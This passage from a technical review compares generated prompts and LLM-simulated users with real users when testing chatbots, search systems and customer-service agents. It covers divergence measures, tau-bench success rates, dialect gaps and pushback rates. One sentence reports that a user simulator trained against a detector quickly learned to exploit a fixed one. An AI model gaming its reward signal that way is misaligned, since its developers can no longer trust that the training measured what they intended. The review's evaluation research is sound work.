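Total variation distance works for topics as well as for demographics, but Kucia and Gawlik report the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each set with the average of the two. If *P*(*c*) and *Q*(*c*) are the shares of category *c* in the two sets, and *M*(*c*) is the average of these shares, then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}$$

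Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose one of the two sets, draws a request from it and reveals only the topic. The divergence is the average amount of information, in bits, that the topic gives about which set was chosen. It is 0 if each topic has the same share of both sets, and 1 if the sets have no topics in common, because the topic then identifies the set.

For example, a software company might compare real and generated messages to its support assistant:

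| Topic | Real | Generated | Average | Contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.075 |
| Billing | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Bugs | 10% | 50% | 30% | 0.105 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.180 |

For passwords, the contribution is ½ × 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.4) + ½ × 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.4), or 0.175 − 0.1. The total of 0.18 is a serious mismatch, although it may look small on a scale from 0 to 1. The total variation distance is 40 percentage points, and someone who guessed the source of each message from its topic alone would be right 70% of the time.

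A topic that is missing from one set adds half of its share in the other set to the divergence, measured in bits. If 10% of real messages were about refunds and the generator never produced any, that topic would add 0.05 bits. Merging two categories lowers the divergence or leaves it unchanged, so figures based on different categories are not comparable.

Chance produces some divergence too. For a random sample of *n* requests sorted into *K* categories, the divergence between the sample and the population it came from averages roughly

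$$\frac{K-1}{8\,n\ln 2}$$

With ten categories and 100 requests, this is about 0.016 bits. A sample of 100 could therefore easily reveal a mismatch as large as the one in the table, but not one of 0.01 bits.

### Student questions in Warsaw

MiNIonek is a chatbot that answers questions about timetables, scholarships and other administrative matters at a faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology. It searches the faculty's web pages and documents, and a language model writes an answer from the results. Before the chatbot launched, Kucia and Gawlik had Google's Gemini Notebook generate 1,851 questions from these sources. They also asked students what questions they had recently needed answered and, after removing duplicates, had 322 questions from 89 students.

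The study generated its questions from documents rather than personas, so it can't show what personas add or distort. It is still useful because it covers most of the comparison procedure. Two annotators who study at the faculty sorted the student questions by task and finalized the categories before anyone labelled the generated questions.

| | Generated | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,851 | 322 |
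| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Median length | 15 words | 6 words |
| Share in the three most common categories | 37.3% | 59.0% |
| Different sources needed | 165 | 53 |
| Share answered by the three most needed sources | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| No single source with the answer | 0% | 49% |

A randomly chosen generated question would be longer than a randomly chosen student question at least 92% of the time. One generated question was about the administrative conditions for registering for the next semester, while students wrote things like "Timetable?" and "Session end date?".

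Class schedules made up 27.0% of the student questions and 8.3% of the generated ones. The share of questions about internships was more than four times as high in the generated set as in the real one, and the share about theses was about five times as high. The generator wrote no questions about the academic calendar, which made up 7.5% of what students asked. The divergence between the two sets of category shares was 0.203 bits, a little more than in the software example, and the missing calendar questions account for nearly a fifth of it. Real demand was probably even more concentrated, because Kucia and Gawlik had removed the duplicates.

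The sets are of very different sizes, which could itself produce a divergence. To test this, Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random subsets of 165 generated questions, matching the number of student questions with a known source, and compared the category shares in each subset with those in the full generated set. The average divergence was 0.016 bits, close to the 0.017 given by the formula above, and 95% of the values fell between 0.007 and 0.031. Reducing the generated set to this size therefore produces less than a tenth of the divergence between the generated and student questions.

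Generating more questions would not have helped either. A subset of 165 questions included 93% of the categories in the full set, so the other 1,686 mostly covered more documents and added few new kinds of need.

This test doesn't account for chance variation among the students, whose questions aren't independent because many submitted several. But even if each of the 89 students counted as one question, the formula would give about 0.034 bits, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The students who answered the survey could still differ from those who would use the chatbot, and they may have written more briefly than they would in a conversation.

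The mismatch affected which search method looked best. Kucia and Gawlik tested three, two of which match questions to documents by meaning alone. The third also matches keywords. They measured how often the right source was among the first five results, using only questions with a known source:

| Search method | Generated | Students | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, ChromaDB software | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 s |
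| Meaning, Qdrant software | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 s |
| Meaning and keywords, Qdrant software | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 s |

Adding keywords to the Qdrant search raised its success rate by nearly five points on the generated questions, which were long and contained many words to match. It did not help on the students' short questions. A developer who relied on the generated set would therefore have chosen a method that took eight times as long as the fastest one without finding more answers.

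The three methods appear to have been about equally good for students. Kucia and Gawlik's claim that the ranking of the methods inverts is too strong, because the difference between 54.5% and 52.7% is only three questions out of 165.

A crude rule that always returns the five most requested sources would have scored 54.5% on the student questions, and none of the methods did better. The comparison isn't fair, because the rule depends on already knowing what students ask, but it shows how much of a score can come from a few popular sources.

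Performance fell within six of the seven largest categories that appear in both sets, so the mix of topics can't be the only cause of the lower scores. Generating more questions about schedules and fewer about internships would therefore have left most of the problem unsolved.

The 49% of student questions without a single static source depended on the student's circumstances, needed live information or were too ambiguous. The generator wrote only questions that a document could answer, so the generated test did not measure whether the chatbot would ask for clarification, decline or refer the student to a person when it should.

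A generator can produce unanswerable questions if its designers ask for them. In *CoverSynth*, Sharma, Shanker and colleagues (2026) start with an answerable question and change it in one respect, for example by adding a false premise or making a reference ambiguous. They keep the result only if one model confirms the intended flaw and another tries to answer the question and fails.

Sharma and colleagues at the data company Scale AI aim to cover every kind of question a system might face rather than match real demand. Their generated questions were far harder than human-written ones. On one document collection, all 12 search systems they tested found every necessary document for 91% of the human-written questions but only 12% of the generated ones. Generated questions can therefore be easier or harder than human ones, depending on what the generator is told to do.

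### Car searches written with personas

Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues did use personas in *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026). They worked with Autotrader UK, an online car marketplace that was testing a search box that accepts ordinary language. They wanted to train a parser, a small model that turns a typed query into search fields such as make, model and maximum price.

They started with records of real searches, each a list of fields and values. Six language models wrote queries for these records under nine prompt designs, producing 118,098 queries. The plainest design gave the model only the search fields and a general instruction. The other designs added one or more of the following:

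- **Demographic descriptions:** a British postcode area and 3 to 15 facts about its residents, such as age bands and shopping habits
- **Personality cues:** instructions based on the same five traits as in Nemotron-Personas, such as more hedging for a neurotic shopper
- **Adjectives:** suggested words such as "sporty" or "decent"
- **Syntax instructions:** a required form, such as a noun phrase or a string of keywords, with two examples

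The team tested demographic descriptions only on their own, but tested the other three additions in every combination. The search records determined what each shopper wanted, so the personas were supposed to affect only the wording. The study therefore can't show whether personas lead a model to choose realistic topics.

The team compared the generated queries with 15,304 queries that people typed into Autotrader's search box over one month. The real queries averaged 4.8 words, while the generated ones averaged 17.6. Almost half of the real queries had one or two words, such as "BMW 330i", compared with 0.9% of the generated ones.

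Part of the difference comes from the search records, because the generated queries expressed about twice as many constraints as the real ones (5.1 against 2.4, counting only fields that both sets could contain). Constraints can't explain all of it, though, because queries from nine people the team recruited averaged 14.3 words for only 2.7 constraints. These people expressed nearly the same number of constraints as real shoppers but used three times as many words. They wrote most when the team showed them a scenario (15.0 words on average) and less when they made up their own search (9.5 words). Queries that people write for a study can therefore be a poor substitute for logged ones.

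To compare whole sets of queries, Ventirozos and colleagues turned each query into an embedding and treated it as a point on a sphere. They then fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each set and measured the distance between the two distributions. The distances have no simple interpretation on their own, but comparing them shows which designs came closest to real traffic. The last column gives the F1 score of a parser trained on queries from each design, which combines the share of the correct fields that the parser finds with the share of its predicted fields that are correct.

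| What the prompt added | Distance from real queries | Average words | Parser score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 902 | 15.3 | 76.0 |
| Demographic descriptions | 894 | 18.9 | 79.2 |
| Personality cues | 927 | 20.8 | 78.0 |
| Adjectives | 945 | 16.5 | 77.7 |
| Syntax instructions | 842 | 15.7 | 76.9 |
| Personality, adjectives and syntax | 813 | 17.3 | 79.6 |

The four designs that included syntax instructions produced the queries closest to real traffic, whatever else the prompt contained. Demographic descriptions made only a small difference, and personality cues on their own moved the queries further away. This is discouraging for developers who hope that a detailed persona will make a model type like a real person, because the most effective addition was a direct instruction about form, which isn't part of a persona.

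Even the closest design produced queries about three and a half times as long as real ones. Of these queries, 88% contained a word that expresses a limit or an order, such as "under" or "within", compared with 17% of real queries.

Closeness to real traffic didn't reliably predict which queries were best for training. The rank correlation between distance and parser score was −0.35, so closer designs did slightly better, but a pattern this weak could easily arise by chance with only nine designs. The correlation was −0.92 when the team instead measured distance from the 1,058 queries its recruits wrote from scenarios.

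The parser scores come from tests on the 1,214 queries that the recruits wrote, most of them from those same scenarios, so the result mainly shows that training queries help when they resemble the test queries. It isn't strong evidence that realism is useless. A parser trained on more realistic queries might have done better with real shoppers, but the team never tested a parser on real traffic.

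In *SimEval-IR* (2026), closeness to real behaviour did go with more useful results. The study used simulated searchers to rank search systems from best to worst. Simulators that more closely matched how far down the results real people click tended to produce rankings that agreed better with one based on standard relevance judgments (a correlation of −0.43 between distance from real click depth and agreement, over 48 cases). This doesn't contradict Autotrader's finding, which concerned training rather than evaluation.

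Making generated queries look more realistic can also make them less faithful to the intended search. Ventirozos and colleagues examined 927 generated queries that every parser got wrong, and a panel of three language models judged that 37% no longer matched the intended search, usually because a constraint was missing. The share was 42% for the design that combined personality, adjectives and syntax, and 28% for personality alone. This probably happened because the models had to fit six constraints into a few keywords and dropped words such as "under", whereas real shoppers write short queries because they want few things. The panel was too strict, rejecting 40 of 100 cases that a researcher also checked, while the researcher rejected 25. However, dropped constraints were common in the researcher's check too.

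The demographic descriptions also caused an error. One search record contained neither a place nor a price, but Gemini wrote a request for the cheapest matching Volvo within 30 miles of Doncaster, because the persona lived there and preferred low prices. The survey research suggested that models might turn a persona's most prominent attributes into the content of a request, and Gemini did so here despite instructions to express only the given search.

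### The Coverage Illusion at a Danish encyclopedia

In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied when a search needs help from a language model, using a system that answers questions from the Danish National Encyclopedia's roughly 240,000 articles. In one method, HyDE, the model invents a possible answer and the system looks for articles that resemble it. HyDE found sources for more queries than a search by meaning and keywords, but the whole process took 96 seconds per query instead of 37.

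The comparison used 1,000 real queries and three generated sets of 1,000 each. GPT-5.2 wrote the first set from encyclopedia articles, without personas. An older model then rewrote these queries as keywords for the second set and as conversational questions for the third.

On the generated sets, methods that used a language model found sources for 93% to 95% of queries. Hussain and Nielbo conclude that, judging by the generated sets, more than 90% of queries need a language model's help, but only 27.8% of real queries do. They call this gap the Coverage Illusion.

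The two percentages measure different things. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which the less resource-intensive search found nothing. By that rule, about 21% to 38% of generated queries would need help, depending on the set, a range that includes the real figure. The headline comparison therefore greatly exaggerates the gap.

The difference is more convincing when a developer has to choose between two designs. Hussain and Nielbo tested a system that first runs the search that needs less processing and uses a language model only if that search finds nothing. On real queries, this system scored 4.08 out of 5 for answer quality, against 3.94 for using HyDE every time, and took about a third less time. Using HyDE every time scored higher on two of the three generated sets, and the two designs scored almost the same on the third. As in Warsaw, a developer who tested only on generated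 questions could have chosen extra processing that real users didn't need.

The keyword set shows that matching the average length of real queries isn't enough to make invented ones realistic. Its queries averaged 6.5 words and the real ones 7.0, yet the cheaper search found sources for only about 62% of the keyword queries, compared with 72% of the real ones. Real users tended to name a topic, such as human anatomy, which often matches an article directly, while the rewritten queries described a topic with a string of related terms. The rewritten queries were also much more uniform, since 95% were in keyword style, compared with 40% of the real ones, and almost none had only one word. This encyclopedia declines to answer when it finds no source, so the quality scores might differ in a system that answers from the model's own knowledge.

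### How much of this applies to general chat

No published study appears to have had a model write opening requests from personas and compared them directly with WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M. The best evidence on invented requests comes from search and question-answering, where people type with a narrow purpose, though some of it probably applies to chat. In these studies, the generated requests reflected the documents or search constraints given to the generator, and a persona could influence chat requests in the same way.

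The difference in length found in the search studies does not carry over to chat, where simulated messages can be too short. According to *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), WildChat users wrote an average of 113 words per message, while a simulated user with a persona and a goal wrote 75. Part of the gap may exist because people often paste an essay or a block of code into a chatbot, and a few very long messages can raise the average even if most are brief. A developer who shortened every generated request because of the search studies could make a set of chat requests less realistic.

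Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of whether simulated users raise the same topics as real ones, in *PRISM-X*. They invited 530 participants from the PRISM study to talk with four models, then had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. They gave GPT-4o the person's demographics, self-described values and stated preferences for AI behaviour. The real and simulated participants each had four conversations, one on anything they liked and the others on their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing.

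A computer grouped the opening messages by topic. Groups with messages mostly from simulated users tended to be about familiar policy questions, such as remote work, universal basic income and work-life balance. Some groups contained only messages from people, about abortion, Israel and Palestine, and immigration to the United Kingdom. Kirk and colleagues think safety training makes models avoid raising such subjects. People also wrote about events after GPT-4o's training data ended, which a simulated user can't bring up unless someone supplies the information.

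The simulated users also resembled one another far more than the real ones did, especially when they talked about emotional wellbeing. An automated grader rated the simulated users' messages 2.3 out of 10 for naturalness, compared with 7.3 for the human messages, and found that the simulated users repeated details from their profiles much more often. The experiment used GPT-4o, an old model, and prescribed three of the four subjects, so it doesn't show how often people would raise those subjects unprompted. It does show that a model can choose the wrong topics even when given a good deal of information about a real person.

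*Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) reports that persona-generated prompts had less varied vocabulary than human-written ones on every measure. Doan and colleagues tested more directly whether personas change how a model writes. They had a model rewrite 800 existing prompts as a given persona would, keeping the request the same. When the persona was a short description in the style of Persona Hub, a judging model detected the persona's writing style in 5.5% of the rewrites, barely more than the 3.1% without any persona. When the persona was a profile of about 280 words that specified punctuation, typing errors, abbreviations and similar habits, the figure was 69.2%.

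When Doan and colleagues added writing habits to personas from Persona Hub and Nemotron-Personas, the rewritten messages contained greetings, slang and emoji several times as often as real WildChat messages. Telling the model to use at most two such markers per message made the text more natural. Personas described as writing long messages made the requests longer, but those described as writing short ones barely shortened them.

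Asking a language model is a risky way to check whether invented requests look real. In a small blind test by Doan and colleagues, models judged 83% to 89% of the rewritten messages to be human-written and did no better than chance at telling them from real ones. Human experts accepted 59% of the rewritten messages as human-written, but a trained classifier could separate them from the originals.

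## Checking how simulated users behave in conversation

A model that writes a realistic first message can still behave unrealistically later in the conversation. Once the assistant replies, the simulated user has to decide what to reveal, when to object and when to give up. Researchers check this behaviour by giving people and models the same tasks with the same assistant, then comparing the conversations and their outcomes.

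### The tasks in τ-bench

Many of these comparisons use *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of τ²-Bench and τ³-Bench. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each, the agent has a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written company policy. A language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see.

In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of these, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. Yao and colleagues worded each instruction so that only one outcome is correct. A program marks the conversation as a success if the final database matches that outcome and the agent's messages contain the required information (here, the two amounts).

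The instructions also specify how the model should act. The customer with the water bottle is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". Researchers who give the task to a person should leave this out, because they need to observe the person's own manner. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, a 2026 study that gave people τ²-bench tasks, kept every goal and constraint but dropped the prescribed demeanour.

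### Success by dialect and country

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then picked 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five. About 40 people in each of several groups, from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, attempted four tasks each, with GPT-4o still as the agent.

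To measure how well the simulated customers stood in for people, the team adapted a measure called expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

Here $s_i$ is the agent's success rate on tasks at difficulty level *i*, and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level. Suppose two levels are equally common. The agent succeeds 20% of the time at one level and 80% at the other with simulated customers, but 40% and 60% with people. Its average success rate is 50% with both groups, but the calibration error is 20 points.

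With American participants overall, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time and the calibration error was 15.1 points. The results differed sharply between speakers of Standard American English and speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety spoken mainly by Black Americans:

| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
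| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference in success between the two American groups remained significant after the team accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It grew with age, reaching 19 points among people aged 55 and over, though only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. The differences between countries were not significant.

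The study can't show that dialect itself caused the agent to fail more often. Seshadri and colleagues recruited White participants who said they mostly spoke Standard American English and Black participants who said they mostly spoke AAVE, so the groups differed in more than dialect. The participants also reported how they usually speak, which may differ from how they typed to a shop.

The two columns are also connected. Every group is compared with the same simulated benchmark, which averages 50% because the team chose equal numbers of tasks from each level. AAVE speakers average 39.4%, and that gap accounts for about 10.6 of their 20.3 points of calibration error. The rest comes from differences at individual levels that cancel out in the average.

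An agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Conversations with people also failed for different reasons than those with simulated users. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone for 62% of the human failures and 40% of the simulated ones. People misunderstood the task or completed only part of it. Some of these failures may come from the experiment, since a paid participant can forget a requirement that a real customer would care about.

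### How simulated customers differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison with all 165 tasks. They recruited 451 people in the United States and collected three human conversations per task, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Then 31 models played the same customers.

The team combined six scores into a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Four of them concern behaviour:

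- **Communication style**, such as politeness and length
- **Information pattern**, or how much the customer reveals at once
- **Clarification**, including questions and expressions of doubt
- **Reaction to errors**, such as frustration or a change of approach

The fifth score is 100 minus the calibration error in percentage points, and the sixth measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's. The index is the plain average of all six. For each behaviour, the team compared the model's figure *M* with the human figure *H*:

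$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H} \times 100$$

GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 2 × 15.3/64.3 × 100, or about 48. Some of its other habits were just as far from people's:

| Share of customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
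| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index. Groups of human participants scored 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compared them with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, lower than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 69.5.

Simulated customers tended to cooperate too readily and give too much information at once. In a task about returning an air purifier, GPT-4o wrote full sentences, volunteered context and finished in three turns. A person doing the same task typed fragments such as a name and postcode, answered one question at a time, and took eight turns. When an agent brought up the wrong airline booking, another participant bluntly repeated that it was wrong, whereas GPT-4o apologised and accepted a change to it.

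The index can hide differences that matter for a particular use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 8.1 points, the same as the average between groups of people, but its index was only 60.3 because its messages were so unlike theirs. It might work well for estimating an agent's success rate but poorly for testing whether the agent can handle curt messages. The scores for reactions to errors are approximate because the team counted words and phrases in all messages without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

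Telling the model to act more like a person didn't fix the problem. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. It became less polite, which made it more like people, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, about twice the human rate. It also showed less emotion, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

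### Are the simulated tasks too easy or too hard?

The two studies seem to disagree about whether simulated users make an agent's tasks easier. Zhou and colleagues found that most general-purpose simulators did. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation understated success on the hardest tasks. On tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants.

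Part of this second result may be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. Selecting tasks with no successes therefore includes some on which the agent was merely unlucky, and the success rate would rise on a new set of runs even if the same model played the customer.

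Figures from Yao and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the rise. Their GPT-4o agent succeeded on 61.2% of attempts at shop tasks, and the chance that it would succeed eight times in a row on the same task averaged just under 25%. That chance would be only 2% if all tasks were equally hard, and 61.2% if the agent always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the others. A beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, fits the real figures when its two parameters are about 0.86 and 0.54. For a task with *k* successes in five runs, the expected success rate on new runs is then

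$$\frac{0.86+k}{0.86+0.54+5}$$

For the tasks with no successes, this is about 13%. Regression to the mean could therefore explain a little under half of the rise from 0% to 30.8%. It can't explain the result for tasks with three successes out of five, where the formula predicts 60% and the American participants achieved 39.0%. The estimate is rough because Yao and colleagues used an older model as the customer, Seshadri and colleagues edited the instructions, and there were only three tasks at each level.

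Another result from *Lost in Simulation* fits this explanation. When the team told the simulated customers to be less polite and reran the 18 tasks, 11 moved to a different difficulty level. The fitted curve predicts that about 11 would have moved by chance with no change to the prompt, although Seshadri and colleagues took the result as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt.

Chance also inflates the calibration error. With three tasks per level and five runs per task, the curve would show an average error of roughly 10 points even if every task were as hard with people as with simulated customers. The error for speakers of Standard American English, 11.7 points, is barely above that, so it is weak evidence of a mismatch. The error for AAVE speakers, 20.3 points, is well above it. This inflation doesn't affect the difference in success between the two groups, because that comparison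 doesn't involve simulated customers.

The overall averages agree better than the headline findings do. New simulated runs of the 18 tasks should succeed about 52% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the American participants, so simulation was somewhat too easy in this study too. Almost all of that gap comes from the AAVE speakers.

Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem by sorting tasks by their average result across all simulators, which is much less noisy than five runs. However, they kept only conversations in which a model judged that the participant had followed the instructions and answered the survey responsibly. This probably removed some failures caused by participants, so the gap might have been wider without the filter.

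The studies give good evidence that simulation usually makes these tasks too easy on average. It remains uncertain whether people really do better than simulated users on the hardest tasks. A researcher could find out by using one set of simulated runs to sort the tasks by difficulty and comparing people with a second set.

Task success is an imperfect measure. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures. A customer may be satisfied without noticing that the agent changed the wrong record, but the program can also reject a reasonable solution.

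### Feedback and pushback in ordinary chats

People in these experiments played customers with assigned problems, while conversation logs show what people do when the problem is their own. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) selected 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which someone spent at least four messages on one task. They summarised each task and had seven simulated users attempt it with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

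The team compared real and simulated users on eight dimensions: what they asked for, the feedback they gave, their emotions, the personal details they revealed, their apparent knowledge, the length of their messages, their language and their mistakes. Six of the seven simulated users were general models given a prompt. They were easier to talk to than the real users, giving much more positive feedback and disclosing more about themselves, including their relationships and plans. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the prompted models wrote between 309 and 2,102.

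Personas written for the task made the disclosure problem worse. With a generic persona, "a human user", the total variation distance between simulated and real users in the personal details they disclosed was 50 to 58 percentage points across the three models tested. With a persona such as a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes, it was 78 to 92 points.

The simulated users also asked for different kinds of help than real users with the same goal. Real people applying for jobs mostly asked the assistant to write or edit something, such as a résumé, while the users simulated by GPT-4o-mini tended to ask for advice on how to improve one. A test with these simulated users would therefore measure the assistant's advice more than its writing.

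None of this shows whether a simulated user responds to what the assistant has just said. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) searched WildChat for replies in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed the user's stated opinion. Huang then had models write the user's next message and compared it with the real one. Pushback included doubting or rejecting the assistant's reply and insisting on one's own position.

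| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Luna, the main simulator in the study, pushed back just as often when the assistant agreed with the user as when it disagreed. Sonnet and Opus responded to disagreement about as strongly as people did, but they pushed back far too often in both cases. The Sonnet and Opus results come from only about 200 conversations.

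Luna's reactions depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed an opinion, Luna pushed back 16% of the time if another model judged the opinion correct and 58% of the time if that model judged it incorrect. Real users pushed back 7% and 12% of the time, respectively. In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then restated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

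The mismatch may be smaller than it appears in the table. After a challenge, about a fifth of Luna's messages complained that the assistant had misunderstood the request. Huang didn't count these complaints as pushback, but a model that reviewed 40 of them classified about half as insisting on the original position. Counting that half as pushback would shrink the difference between Luna and real users from 12 percentage points to between 5 and 8. Models also did all the labelling, and the study covers only clear challenges.

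These simulated users often object more than people do, whereas the simulated customers in τ-bench objected too little. A developer therefore can't assume that a simulated user will always be too agreeable. The difference matters most in tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in when a user disagrees. If Luna played the user, it would push back mainly when the assistant was wrong, so the test would rarely check whether the assistant gives in when it is right.

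Huang tried two remedies. Showing Luna how real users had replied in similar situations brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs but did not make it respond more to disagreement. Telling Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, did make it respond more, but it still disputed challenges it judged wrong about as often as before.

Simulated users can also make unrealistic decisions. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), Chen compared simulated customers with the customers in 2,790 real sales conversations. After a sales pitch, the simulated customers were still considering the purchase 75% of the time, while the real ones were 45% of the time. The mismatch was greatest for people who decided not to buy, so a sales agent tested on simulated customers would get little practice with refusals.

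In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) asked models to decide, as a user would, whether to rely on an AI's answer after seeing only its opening words. They compared the decisions with published human results for five subjects, including mathematics and law. The most accurate model's estimates of the differences between subjects were off by an average of 8.3 percentage points. Assuming no differences would have given a smaller error of 4.6 points.

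### Models trained to imitate users

Most simulated users are assistant models that have been trained to be clear and helpful, then told to play a person. Some researchers instead train a model on the user's side of real conversations to predict what a person would type next. The best-known example is UserLM-8B, which was trained on WildChat.

In the study by Liu and colleagues, UserLM came closest to real users on most measures. On feedback, it was 6.7 percentage points away from them, compared with 25 to 45 for the prompted models. But the real conversations came partly from WildChat, so UserLM may have been trained on some of them. It also had a much smaller vocabulary than the real users.

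UserLM did worse in τ-bench, where the customer has to remember detailed instructions. Its User-Sim Index was 62.0, and the other three specialised models that Zhou and colleagues tested scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The agent succeeded less often with each of the four than with people, which the team attributes to the models' difficulty following the task. UserLM sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

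Newer models combine realistic language with better memory for the task. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) first trained UserLM-2.0 to imitate WildChat users. They then rewarded it for conveying everything the user wanted, ending the conversation at the right time, and fooling a detector that distinguishes simulated users from real ones. They retrained the detector regularly because the model quickly learned to exploit a fixed one.

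The team counted a simulated conversation as valid if it avoided basic errors, ended properly, conveyed at least 80% of the user's goal and fooled at least one of three detectors. By this standard, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator, 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 80.2% for real conversations. UserLM-2.0's rate fell to 13% when a task had seven parts, so it still often fails on the complicated requests that developers may most want to test.

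Gul and colleagues also measured how quickly users reveal what they want. Real users revealed 56% of their goal in the first message, while two assistants prompted to act as users revealed 70% and 77%. UserLM-2.0 was closer to real users on this measure, but it used 59 words for each part of the goal, compared with 34 for real users.

When the team used a language model instead of a trained detector to judge naturalness, the simulator became less natural than one trained with no reward for naturalness. Language models also judged realism poorly when Doan and colleagues tested them on single messages. People can be fooled too. In a test reported in *TRACER* (2026), annotators saw a real conversation and a simulated one side by side. They identified the human in over 98% of cases when the simulated user was a general-purpose model, but in only 49.5%, no better than guessing, when it was a model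 trained to imitate users.

Simulated users can sound human without reacting realistically. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), adding retrieved material to the prompt made the wording of 11 out of 12 simulators closer to real users'. On each measure of whether simulators gave the assistant realistic feedback, only three of the ten simulators with complete results improved. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several methods using 483 of the human conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected. The methods that sounded most human were often not the ones that best reproduced when and how the agent failed.

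Training can also bring outcomes with simulated users closer to outcomes with people. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, trained a simulator on human conversations, including some in which people had explained why they sent each message. They also trained it to reproduce 13 awkward habits of real users, such as changing the requirements halfway through or refusing to clarify. On τ-bench, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time when people played the customer and 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when three leading general-purpose models did. With every simulator trained for the purpose, including those from other teams, the success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of the rate with people.

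The advantage may be smaller than it looks. Phan and colleagues say the agent was GPT-5.5, but 63.6% is exactly the rate Zhou and colleagues measured with people as the users and GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, a better agent would explain some of the higher success with general-purpose models.

They also trained agents with their simulator. When nine other simulators played the users, these agents outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user.

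## Finding out whether hard cases are present

A prompt set may lack the requests that a developer most needs to test, even if it has the right mix of topics and its simulated users react realistically to most replies. These hard cases are rare, high-stakes or difficult for the system to handle well. Most of them barely affect an average, so a developer has to look for them separately.

### Four kinds of hard case

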